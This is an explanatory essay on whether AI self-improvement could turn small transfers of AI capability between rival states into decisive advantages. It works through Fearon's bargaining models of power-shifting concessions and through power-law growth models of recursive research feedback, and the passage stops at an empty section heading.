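# Whether AI self-improvement turns small capability concessions into decisive advantages

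## The question and the ideas it rests on

States often settle disputes by giving something up. Some concessions, such as a sum of money, do little to change who would win a later dispute, while others, such as a mountain pass, strengthen the receiver and let it demand more. Conceding frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, also strengthens the receiver. It may be an extreme case, because AI systems can help with research that produces better ones. If that help is strong enough, a small transfer of AI capability could grow into a large shift of power between states.

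Suppose one state leads in AI and a rival is a year behind. The rival is making trouble on a border and offers to stop if the leader hands over a model that the leader's laboratories replaced six months ago. This seemingly small concession would leave the leader ahead, but the rival could use the model in its own AI research, narrow the gap before the next negotiation, and then ask for a newer model. On one view, the leader should refuse this and every similar trade, even if refusing means war, because the harm from conceding any frontier AI has no upper limit.

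Real dealings between the United States and China are messier, but they already link technology policy to keeping relations calm. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended a pause on its export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which preserved a trade truce while China waited to see how Washington would enforce new chip rules.

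### Why states usually prefer a deal to a war

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep. The political scientist Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why two governments that know this do not settle beforehand. He illustrated the point with two players who have $100 to divide and can fight if they cannot agree. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100, so it is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to either player. Both players therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to a fight. In these splits, each player's share can be anywhere between $30 and $70, a range of $40, which equals the total cost of fighting.

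The result rests on three fairly weak assumptions. Each side has some true probability of winning, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Neither government likes gambling for its own sake. And the two can divide what they are disputing, or use money or favours to make up for an uneven division. If these assumptions hold, a government's expectation of gain is not enough to explain a war. Something must also have kept that government from getting most of the gain without fighting.

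Fearon found two explanations convincing. The first is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff, so the two can miss a deal that both would prefer to war. The second is a commitment problem. Such a deal fails because the side that grows stronger cannot guarantee that it won't demand more later, as no court or police force can make governments keep their word.

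A commitment problem can lead to war even when both governments understand each other perfectly and want to avoid it. A declining state can find it rational to attack, and in Fearon's account its motive is fear of "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, rather than fear of a later invasion.

### Goods that change the next bargain

Power can shift because of events outside the bargain, such as one economy growing faster than another, or because of the bargain itself. Suppose the bargaining in the $100 example is repeated. If player A gives player B $10 in cash and B spends it on dinner, the next round starts from the same position as the first, and A need never accept less than $30. But suppose A instead gives up a hill, also worth $10, and holding it raises B's chance of winning a fight from 50 to 60 per cent. Fighting is now worth $40 to B and only $20 to A,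 so B can push A down towards $20 in every later round. A should therefore count those later losses when deciding whether to give up the hill. B could promise never to use the hill as leverage, but would be free to break that promise whenever it would gain from doing so.

Fearon's historical example is Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon presented this only as a possible case of a commitment problem, and noted that private information also complicated the bargaining.

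The worry is that one small concession leads to another until nothing remains. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, examined this with a formal model in which the current division of territory determines each side's odds of winning a future war. Fearon thought the same problem could arise between firms dividing a market under threat of a price war, or between parties negotiating an electoral system that will determine their later strength.

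Transfers of strength can also make war less likely. A state that is pulling ahead gives its rival a reason to strike early, and it can weaken that reason by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain something too, and Fearon's 1995 article interprets the practice in this way. A leader in AI might consider sharing an older model for the same reason, even without a territorial dispute.

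### What a state can concede in AI

A concession here is anything one side gives up or tolerates that raises a rival's AI capability. The most complete kind is a transfer of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights file and enough computing power can run the model and train it further.

A state can also concede research methods: training recipes, algorithms and the results of failed experiments. These spread through papers, code and people who change jobs. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), pointed out that software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one party's use of them leaves no less for others. Unlike a state that cedes an island, a state that hands over a copy of its model weights keeps what it gave and loses only some of its lead. Handing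 over a copy is also harder to reverse, because an army can retake an island but nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy of a file. But Bostrom added that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so whoever had the idea first may keep an effective monopoly for a while even after publishing it.

Chips are more like ordinary goods, because a government can count them, they wear out, and the supply can stop. By late 2025 the United States was allowing the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to vetted Chinese customers. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told lawmakers that President Trump had first asked for half the proceeds and had settled for 25 per cent. Washington received money in that deal, not calmer relations. Approvals can also overstate the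 size of the concession, since a licence adds nothing to a rival's capability until the chips arrive. In November 2026 a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), put the approvals at close to 900,000 chips, but a US commerce official had told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

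The least visible way to make a concession is to leave theft unpunished. Much of the argument in 2026 concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said this had shortened the companies' development times significantly and cut their costs. China dismissed the claims shortly before planned talks between the two countries (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). It also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation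 attacks*, 2026). Enforcement therefore risks retaliation, and a government that ignores distillation to avoid that risk is making a concession even if it has signed no agreement.

### Research feedback and decisive advantage

AI may differ from an asset like an island in that having it could help someone make more of it. The statistician I. J. Good set out the reason in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century, but no one did.

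Good's argument describes a loop but not how fast it runs. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, progress can slow even as the machines doing the work get better. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore treats the question as one of returns on reinvestment, meaning how much more cognitive ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. "Research feedback" is a plainer name, since what matters is that better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

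Later versions of the argument don't require a machine as capable as Good's. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start from AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They estimated that the total cognitive labour of AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This growth barely affects the combined total while the AI share is small, but once the two are similar in size, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They expected faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. The strength of the feedback within AI research itself is an empirical question.

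The most extreme outcome in this worry is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Bostrom introduced the term in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a demanding standard. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it is relative to its time, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The page adds that dominating the world may take far more than being able to threaten its destruction. For example, a country with a large nuclear arsenal can do terrible damage to its rivals and still be unable to govern them.

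Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these ideas in a widely read 2024 essay. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, he expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027, and vastly superhuman systems about a year later because AI would take over AI research. He expected those systems to give whoever had them a decisive military advantage. Theft was a large part of the argument. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner wrote that China had a clear path to competing unless American laboratories drastically improved their security.

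### From a transfer to a refusal

The case for refusing the older model in the opening example depends on a chain with three links.

For a small concession to become a decisive advantage, a transfer today has to raise the rival's capability later. Receiving an older model may well make the rival's researchers more productive at once, but that gain could widen, hold steady or fade, depending on how much better AI speeds up further AI research and on what the rival would have built or copied anyway. If the rival was three months from finishing an equally good model, the transfer saved it three months. Whether three months matters depends on how fast AI is advancing by then.

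Later capability has to turn into relative power. An AI system does not change who would win a war until someone has used it to build weapons, break into networks, gather intelligence or enlarge an economy, and most of that takes factories and time. The rival's gains also have to be measured against the leader's, because the leader keeps improving while the rival catches up.

Finally, relative power has to change what the two states will accept. In the $100 example, the shift from even odds to 60 per cent moved the range of possible deals but did not remove it, because a fight still destroyed $40. A shift of power makes later terms worse for the weaker side. War or flat refusal becomes the better choice today only if those terms worsen by more than a fight would destroy, and no enforceable promise or side-payment can cover the difference.

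### What "unboundedly costly" could mean

Calling a concession "unboundedly costly" adds a claim about the size of the loss to this chain. The phrase has at least three readings, which are easy to confuse.

On one reading, the effect on power *per unit conceded* has no limit. Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war rose by the square root of the fraction of the leader's capability that changed hands. Conceding 1% would then raise the rival's chance by 10 percentage points, ten times the size of the concession. Conceding 0.01% would raise it by 1 percentage point, a hundred times the size of the concession. The ratio grows without limit as the concession shrinks, but the leader's loss still shrinks towards zero. The leader would therefore have good reason to concede sparingly, but not to refuse a small enough trade.

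On a much stronger reading, the leader loses the whole stake however small the concession. Whether it conceded a thousandth of its capability or a millionth, the rival would take everything, perhaps after a delay, so no concession would be small in any useful sense. The loss still couldn't exceed the value of everything the leader has. In Fearon's 1996 model, a state that loses all its territory receives zero from then on. That is the worst outcome the model allows, but it is a finite loss that a government could weigh against the cost and risk of a war.

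The phrase can also mean a loss that no payment could offset. This sense has more to do with what governments value than with how power shifts. Leaders might hold that no amount of money, land or peace on the border could make up for the end of their state or the death of its people. If they hold that without exception, neither the size of the concession nor the size of the risk matters. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such a loss would rule out the trade, and it would also rule out a war that carried the same chance.

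## A bargaining model in which today's concession sets tomorrow's strength

In Fearon's 1996 model, the two states avoid war under fairly general conditions, even though one of them may lose everything in small steps. The prospect that one concession will lead to another is therefore usually not enough to make a state fight over the first. War breaks out only if something else is also true, for example if the good can change hands only in large pieces, or if one small gain sharply improves the rival's odds of winning.

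### The players and the rules

In each period, two states, a rival and a home state, divide a territory. The rival starts the period with a share x, between 0 and 1, and the home state holds the rest. The rival then demands a new share y. If the home state accepts, both sides enjoy their new shares for the period, and the rival starts the next period with y. Otherwise the home state goes to war.

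War in the model is a costly lottery. The winner holds the whole territory from then on, and the loser gets nothing. Whoever wins, each side also bears a one-off cost, c1 for the rival and c2 for the home state. The rival wins with probability p(x), where the power function p converts a share of the territory, x, into a chance of victory.

These odds depend on the old share x, not the new share y, because Fearon pictures the demand as a sudden land grab. If the home state strikes back at once, the rival has had no time to benefit militarily from the new land. If the home state waits, the rival enters the next period with odds of p(y).

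Both states have the same patience, δ. If holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1, holding it forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). The examples below use δ = 0.9, which makes the whole prize worth 10, and set each side's loss from fighting at 1, a tenth of the prize. Neither state has secrets, so neither goes to war by misjudging the other.

The territory can stand for any good that is both worth having and a source of strength. But the amount of territory is fixed, so one side can gain only what the other loses. A state can share AI capability and still keep it, so for AI, x would have to mean the rival's share of the two sides' combined capability.

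### How much the home state will give up

Suppose each state starts with half the territory and p(x) = x, so each side's chance of winning equals its share. If the home state fights now, it has an even chance of winning a prize worth 10 and loses 1 to the war either way, so the expected value of fighting is 4.

Suppose the rival demands 0.51. If the home state accepts, it keeps 0.49 for this period. Its chance of winning a war next period falls to 49 per cent, which makes fighting then worth 3.9, or 3.51 discounted to today. Accepting is therefore worth 0.49 + 3.51 = 4, the same as fighting now. If the rival demanded 0.52, accepting would be worth only 3.9 and the home state would fight, so the rival does best to demand 0.51.

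The same comparison fixes the demand in every period. For a risk-neutral home state, meaning one that cares only about its average gain, the demand y solves

(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c2 = (1 − y) + δ[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c2]

The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is the share the home state keeps for this period plus the value of being able to fight in the next one. Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives a shorter version:

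(1 − δ)y + δp(y) = p(x) + c2(1 − δ)²

The home state's future is worth exactly as much as fighting next period, even though the home state will in fact accept another demand. The proof in Fearon shows this with two bounds. The future is worth at least that much because the home state can always choose to fight next period. It is worth no more because the rival could then have demanded a little extra.

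The rival does not want to provoke a war either. In the example, the home state gets 4 whether it fights or accepts the rival's demand. Peace keeps the whole prize of 10 intact, so the rival gets 6, compared with 4 if it fought. War would reduce the two sides' combined payoff by 2, and the rival gains that full amount by demanding the most the home state will accept.

The argument needs p to be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in territory changes the odds only slightly. The value of accepting a demand then falls without jumps as the demand rises, so the rival can find one that leaves the home state indifferent between accepting and fighting. That demand may be tiny, or may even require the rival to hand some land back. Fearon proved that this is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, the only pair of strategies in which neither side relies on a threat it would not carry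 out. The proof also covers states that dislike risk.

### Losing everything slowly

When p(x) = x, the condition simplifies to y = x + c2(1 − δ)². With δ = 0.9 and c2 = 1, the rival gains 0.01 of the territory in every period. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this "salami tactics", in which each concession is too small to be worth a war.

After 40 periods the rival holds 0.9 of the territory. The home state then has a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize worth 10, and a war would cost it 1, so fighting has an expected value of zero and the state may as well surrender the rest. Real states sometimes fight on in this position, as Finland did in 1939. Fearon suggested that they may want a reputation for resistance, hope for outside help, or have leaders whose interests differ from their citizens'.

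If the territory has no effect on military strength, the rival takes c2(1 − δ) = 0.1 at once and never gains any more. If the territory does affect strength, the home state resists harder, because it is giving up future leverage along with the land. This slows its losses without stopping them, and the rival needs ten periods to gain the same 0.1.

At the start, however, keeping 0.4 of the territory for ever is worth 4 to the home state, and so is losing all of it a hundredth at a time. Eventual elimination can therefore reduce the state's payoff only modestly in this model, because most of the loss lies far in the future. With δ = 0.9, a loss 40 periods away counts for only about 1.5 per cent of the same loss today. A government that cared much more about its country's distant survival would not value the two prospects equally.

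### Offence and defence dominance

The path of concessions depends mainly on how strongly a change in territory affects the odds of winning. International relations scholars use "offence dominance" for situations where attacking and taking territory is relatively easy, and "defence dominance" for those where it is hard. Fearon defines these terms precisely by the slope of p(x) around an equal division. Under offence dominance the slope is steep, so a small gain in territory makes victory much more likely, while under defence dominance it is shallow, so even a fairly small state has a reasonable chance against a larger one.

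The simplest way to vary the slope, b, is to set p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx, with p(x) kept between 0 and 1. Setting b = 1 gives the earlier case. If a rival has half as much territory as the home state, x is one third, and the rival's chance of winning is 33 per cent when b = 1, about 17 per cent when b = 2, and about 42 per cent when b = 0.5.

For any slope other than 1, the division that would stay put if the states ever reached it is

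x = ½ + c2(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

With b = 2 this is 0.4, but the balance is unstable. Any distance from 0.4 grows by about 5 per cent per period. A rival that starts at 0.5 gains only about 0.005 in the first period, half of what it gained when b = 1, because each slice takes more future strength from the home state. But every gain makes the next one larger. The rival reaches 0.75, where it would be certain to win a war, in about 25 periods. The home state would surrender a few periods earlier, once its chance of winning had fallen below one in ten.

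A rival that starts below 0.4 shrinks instead. Although it makes all the offers, it has to keep giving land back to stop the home state from attacking, until it holds 0.1, which is too little for the home state to fight over. The growth in these examples comes entirely from the bargaining, since the territory never becomes more productive.

With b = 0.5, the division is stable when the rival holds 0.7, and the distance from that point shrinks by about 9 per cent per period. A rival that starts at 0.5 gains about 0.018 in the first period, more than in either of the other cases, but its gains then shrink. At 0.7 it would win a war with probability 0.6. Fighting is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the home state, the same as keeping its remaining 0.3 for ever, so the home state will give up no more. If the rival began with 0.9, it would have to return land until its share fell to 0.7.

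Fearon found that steep odds make the bargaining less stable, even though they give the home state more reason to stand firm. A threat to fight over a very small slice of land is never credible, because the damage from a war would exceed the slice's value. When the odds are steep, losing each slice leaves the home state much weaker and more open to the next demand. When they are shallow, the home state loses land faster than it loses strength, so it becomes more willing to fight for what remains.

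### Who is dissatisfied

So far the rival has made all the offers, which is a considerable advantage. To see how much of the result depends on it, Fearon defines a state as dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the present division for ever. For a risk-neutral rival this means that

p(x) > x + c1(1 − δ)

In other words, its chance of winning exceeds its share by more than the cost of war spread over time. With δ = 0.9 and c1 = 1, the gap has to be more than 0.1.

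When p(x) = x, neither state is ever dissatisfied. The rival gains land in that case only because, under the model's rules, it makes the take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the home state made them instead, the home state would gain land.

Fearon proved that if one state is dissatisfied and land keeps moving peacefully in one direction, it must move towards that state. This holds under any bargaining procedure that leaves both sides free to fight in each period. With b = 2, the rival is dissatisfied when it holds between 0.6 and 0.9, so once it passes 0.6 it will keep gaining however the two sides negotiate. Between 0.4 and 0.6 neither state is dissatisfied, and the outcome depends on the procedure. The rival's gains on the 25-period path from 0.5 to certain victory therefore depend at first on its power to make the offers, and later on the steep odds. With b = 0.5, every such procedure leads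 to a division between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Limits of peace by instalments

Later work found further conditions on the peaceful result. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) studied a similar problem, in which a potential aggressor demands concessions under threat of war. They found that a continuous stream of transfers secures peace more effectively than a lump sum, and that risk-neutral parties can sustain peace this way even when the transfers shift the balance of power. If the parties are risk-averse, however, a self-enforcing peace may not exist.

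The two states also need to be similarly patient. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, gave each state its own δ and found that war could then occur if p was steep enough. A state that expects to weaken wants a large share now because that share would give it strength later. A rival that cares little about the future will not give up that much today, even to avoid a war.

### Concessions that come in pieces

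Small concessions keep the peace, but peace may fail if the good can't be divided finely enough. Suppose the territory consists of 20 blocks that can only be transferred whole. Let b = 2, and let the rival hold 13 blocks, or 0.65 of the total. The rival would win a war with probability 0.8, so fighting is worth 7 to it. Keeping 13 blocks forever is worth only 6.5, so it is dissatisfied.

For the home state, fighting now is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. If it gives up one more block, it enjoys the remaining six for a period, which is worth 0.3. After that, its chance of winning is one in ten, and fighting is worth nothing. It therefore prefers to fight now.

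Both states would do better with a lasting settlement that gave the rival 15 blocks. The rival would get 7.5 instead of 7, and the home state 2.5 instead of 1. But the rival cannot commit to stopping there, because once it held 15 blocks it would be certain to win a war and would have every reason to take the other five.

Smaller blocks would help in this case, since the home state would accept a loss of up to about 0.013 of the territory. But that limit shrinks as the states become more patient, to about 0.0008 at δ = 0.99 with the same war costs. Fearon showed that however small the blocks are, a sufficiently patient home state will fight a dissatisfied rival over a single one, because the cost of war comes once, while the loss of strength affects every later bargain.

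If the rival is not dissatisfied, the same reluctance leads to a stalemate rather than war. With p(x) = x, δ = 0.99 and the same 20 blocks, the home state would fight to keep any block, but the rival would rather keep what it has than fight for more, so no territory changes hands.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even these wars are not really about indivisibility. The two states could draw lots for a disputed object, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't because the loser could refuse to hand it over.

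### A jump in the odds

War can also break out over a good that divides perfectly well, if p(x) jumps. Suppose that up to some share x the rival's odds rise smoothly to p, but that any gain beyond x, however small, lifts them at once to p + J. The home state then has to compare fighting at the old odds with giving up a sliver of land and facing the new odds next period. In Fearon, it prefers to fight if

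1 − p − c2(1 − δ) > (1 − δ)(1 − x) + δ[1 − (p + J) − c2(1 − δ)]

for a risk-neutral state. Solving this for the size of the jump gives

J > ((1 − δ)/δ) × (p − x + c2(1 − δ))

Suppose the rival holds half the territory but would win a war with probability 0.65, so that p − x = 0.15. With δ = 0.9 and c2 = 1, the threshold is (0.1/0.9) × 0.25, or about 0.028, so a jump of just under 3 percentage points is enough.

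Calculating the payoffs directly gives the same answer. Fighting now is worth 0.35 × 10 − 1 = 2.5 to the home state. If conceding a small piece of territory raises the rival's odds of winning from 65 to 70 per cent, the home state keeps almost half the territory this period and can fight next period for an expected 2. Conceding is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, so the home state fights. If the rival's odds rose only to 67 per cent, conceding would be worth 2.57, and the home state would concede.

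Satisfying the formula leads to war only if the rival is also dissatisfied with the present division. Here the rival is dissatisfied, because fighting is worth 5.5 to it and the present division is worth 5. If war reduced the rival's payoff by 2 instead of 1, fighting would be worth only 4.5. The home state would still refuse to cross the threshold, but the rival would accept the refusal rather than fight.

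Fearon concluded that if the two states are equally good at turning territory into strength, a jump can cause war only when power is moderately out of balance. Neither side is dissatisfied when they are roughly equal, and a state that is overwhelmingly stronger already holds nearly everything, so it would lose more by fighting than it could gain.

### The river

Fearon's clearest example of a jump involves two states with capitals at opposite ends of a territory and a river exactly halfway between them. A state that controls all the land on its side of the river has a strong defensive position. If it loses any of that land, the enemy can cross and conquer it quickly. The rival's chance of winning is therefore 0 if it holds less than half the territory and 1 if it holds more than half. If it holds exactly half, its chance is between 0.5 and 1, depending on which state is better at turning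 land into military power.

Suppose the river is the border and each state has an even chance of winning a war. With δ = 0.9 and war costs of 1, each would get 4 from a war and 5 from keeping its half, so they stay at peace. Now suppose the rival becomes better organised and its chance of winning rises to 0.65. It would rather fight than keep the river as the border. A strip of land on the home state's bank might satisfy it, if it could promise to stop there. But the strip would give it certain victory in the next period. Conceding the strip would leave the home state with just under half the territory for one period and nothing after that, which is worth less than 0.5, while fighting now is worth 2.5.

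Border fortifications and strategic heights such as the Golan could have the same effect, and Chadefaux gives a state's first nuclear weapon as another example. A government that only imagines such a jump will behave as if it were real. Fearon credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with suggesting that leaders may not think in smooth probabilities. They may instead believe that they have a chance with what they hold now but would be crushed if they gave up any more.

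In Fearon's model, even the smallest jump can cause war if the states are patient enough, so such wars would seem likely wherever there is a river or a mountain range. Powell objected that this result is not generally true. Fearon made the cost of war a fixed amount, which becomes trivial compared with the whole prize as the states become more patient (as δ approaches 1). Powell assumed instead that war destroys a fixed fraction d of all future benefits.

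With that change, the answer depends on who makes the offers. If the dissatisfied state makes them, a jump of any size can still lead to war when the states are patient enough. If the state under pressure to concede makes them, war requires a jump of at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points for a war that destroys a fifth of the prize. That state can absorb a larger loss of power because whoever makes the offers keeps what the two sides save by not fighting. Powell attributed these wars to a change in power too large and rapid for promises to offset, the same cause he gave for wars in which power shifts without any concession.

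### How quickly a gain becomes strength

The thresholds above depend heavily on δ, which usually describes how much a government cares about the future. In this model, δ also depends on how long a period lasts. Fearon pointed out that a period includes both the time a state needs to respond to an offer and the time it needs to turn its latest gain into military strength. If a state can exploit gains faster, periods are shorter, and δ is closer to 1 because people discount next month less than next year.

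For a good that divides smoothly, exploiting each gain sooner makes little difference to how fast the rival's share grows. Suppose δ is 0.9 for a period of one year, and war costs each side as much as a year's enjoyment of the whole territory. With p(x) = x, the rival gains 0.01 of the territory a year. If exploiting a gain takes only a month, δ rises to about 0.991 and the war cost becomes 12 in monthly terms. The rival then gains about 0.0009 a month, or 0.011 a year.

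The speed with which the rival can exploit a gain matters much more at a jump. In the earlier case, the rival holds half the territory and would win a war with probability 0.65. If it needs ten years to exploit a gain, δ is about 0.35, and the home state will not fight over a jump of any size, because it would rather keep its half for ten more years, even if it is certain to lose everything afterwards. If the rival needs one year, a jump of about 2.8 percentage points is enough to make the home state fight, and if it needs one month, about 0.2 points is enough.

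## How a small transfer grows or fades under different growth laws

AI capability can add to itself, whereas land in Fearon's model never produces more land. A transfer that makes a rival 1% more capable today might leave it 10% more capable in two years than it would have been without the transfer, or only 0.1%. The outcome depends on the growth law, the rule that links the current level of capability to how fast it rises.

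### From a gain today to a gain later

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models AI growth as dA/dt = f(A), where A is AI capability and f can be any function. Most researchers use a power law, dA/dt = kA^m, where the constant k sets the overall pace and the growth exponent m sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Growth is linear at m = 0 and exponential at m = 1. When m is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability would pass every finite level, though Ord expects something to stop the real process before then.

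Amplification is the percentage change in later capability caused by a 1% change today. It is easiest to calculate from the time a transfer saves. Suppose a rival is improving by 2 units a month and receives 1 unit. This puts it half a month ahead of its old path, and it stays half a month ahead because its pace depends only on its capability level. If it is later improving by 50 units a month, that half-month lead amounts to 25 units.

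In general, a small gain ε saves a time of ε/f(A₀), where A₀ is capability today. At a later time T, when capability is A_T, the time saved is worth ε × f(A_T)/f(A₀). Calculus gives the same answer. Ord's formula for the time needed to climb from A₀ to A_T is

T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to A_T

Holding T fixed and changing A₀ slightly gives

dA_T/dA₀ = f(A_T)/f(A₀)

This compares absolute amounts. Multiplying by A₀/A_T turns it into a comparison of percentages:

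amplification = [f(A_T)/A_T] ÷ [f(A₀)/A₀]

Each bracket is a monthly percentage growth rate, so amplification is the later growth rate divided by today's. If AI is improving by 5% a month now and by 20% a month in two years, a 1% gain now becomes a 4% gain then. For the power law, amplification simplifies to (A_T/A₀)^(m−1). The table applies this formula to a period in which capability grows a hundredfold.

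| Growth exponent m | Type of growth | Amplification | Growth of the absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | 0.1 | 10 times |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 | 100 times |
| 1.2 | Faster than exponential | 2.5 | 250 times |
| 1.5 | Faster than exponential | 10 | 1,000 times |

A 1% gain fades to 0.1% at m = 0.5 and grows to 10% at m = 1.5. The absolute gap grows in every row, even where the percentage advantage fades, so a widening gap on a chart does not show that a transfer has compounded.

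The date does not appear in the power-law formula, so doubling k brings the hundredfold growth sooner but leaves the amplification over that growth unchanged. Amplification does depend heavily on the amount of growth. With m = 1.2, it is only 1.6 after tenfold growth and reaches 4 after a thousandfold, so an exponent slightly above 1 makes a small transfer important only if much growth remains.

### Why AI researchers could change the exponent

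Ord shows how the exponent could rise as AI takes over research. The starting point is a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher (not patience, as in the bargaining model) and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because easier ideas tend to be found first. If the number of researchers is fixed, m is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the effect of any transfer fades.

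Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. If A measures how efficiently AI uses those computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives the exponent m = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, m is 0.6 with a fixed human workforce, and a 1% gain shrinks to 0.16% as capability rises a hundredfold. With AI researchers, m is 1.2 and the same gain grows to 2.5%, even though new ideas become harder to find at the same rate in both cases. A transfer that would have faded in a field staffed by people could therefore compound in one staffed by AI, if measured returns to research turn out to be high enough.

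*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar boundary differently, using a reproduction number, which is the strength of research feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentage gains, so a reproduction number of 1 corresponds to m = 1 in the power law.

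The feedback in Burtsev's model also depends on how much of AI's potential contribution gets through the development process. Some AI-written research fails evaluation, waits for human review or never makes it into the next system. Suppose the feedback would be 1.5 times as strong as the rising difficulty if every contribution got through, but only 60% do. The reproduction number is then 0.9, and gains fade. If two states received the same model, the gain could compound in one and fade in the other because the second has slower laboratories.

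A government cannot tell from the speed of AI progress whether the reproduction number has passed 1. Burtsev points out that heavy spending or a large research workforce can produce rapid progress while the number is still below 1. A system can also cross that threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, because the amplification is slow at first.

### A 10 per cent head start

When feedback is strong, the same lead can look different in months than as a multiple of capability. Suppose m = 2 and a follower starts with a capability of 1 and would reach the vertical asymptote after 24 months. Under this law, capability is 24 divided by the number of months left before the asymptote, so after t months the follower is at 24/(24 − t).

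The leader starts 10% higher, at 1.1. That puts it 24/1.1 = 21.8 months from its own asymptote, so its capability after t months is 24/(21.8 − t). The ratio lead is how many times more capable the leader is at a given moment, and the time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level.

| Month | Follower | Leader | Ratio lead | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 2.2 months |
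| 12 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.22 | 2.2 months |
| 18 | 4 | 6.3 | 1.57 | 2.2 months |
| 21.6 | 10 | 110 | 11 | 2.2 months |

The follower travels the same path as the leader, 2.2 months later. For most of the two years, capability grows little in 2.2 months, so the ratio stays small. Near the end, capability multiplies many times over in 2.2 months, and the ratio jumps.

The amplification formula is nearly right early on. By month 12 the follower has doubled its capability, so amplification is 2 and the formula turns a 10% advantage into 20%, close to the actual 22%. By month 21.6 the formula gives 100%, while the actual advantage is 1,000%. The formula is exact only for very small changes, and it underestimates the advantage once the time saved is no longer small compared with the time left.

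The same figures apply to a concession if the two paths belong to one rival, with and without a transfer that raises its capability by 10%. At month 21.6, the transfer would leave the rival 11 times as capable as it would otherwise have been. The state making the concession has also been improving, so this difference may be a weaker reason to refuse than it seems.

Suppose a leader is a year ahead and gives its rival a model that the leader's own laboratories replaced six months ago. Assume, generously to the rival, that the model brings it to where the leader stood six months ago. Again let m = 2, with the leader 24 months from its asymptote and the rival 36 months from its own, or 30 after the transfer. The transfer immediately cuts the ratio lead from 1.5 to 1.25. After 18 months, the leader is twice as capable as the rival instead of three times. After 23 months, it is 7 times as capable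 instead of 13.

By then the leader's ratio lead is almost half smaller than it would have been without the concession, but it has still grown from 1.25 to 7. Strong feedback increases the loss from the concession and also widens the lead that remains, provided that both sides follow the same growth law and nothing further leaks across.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

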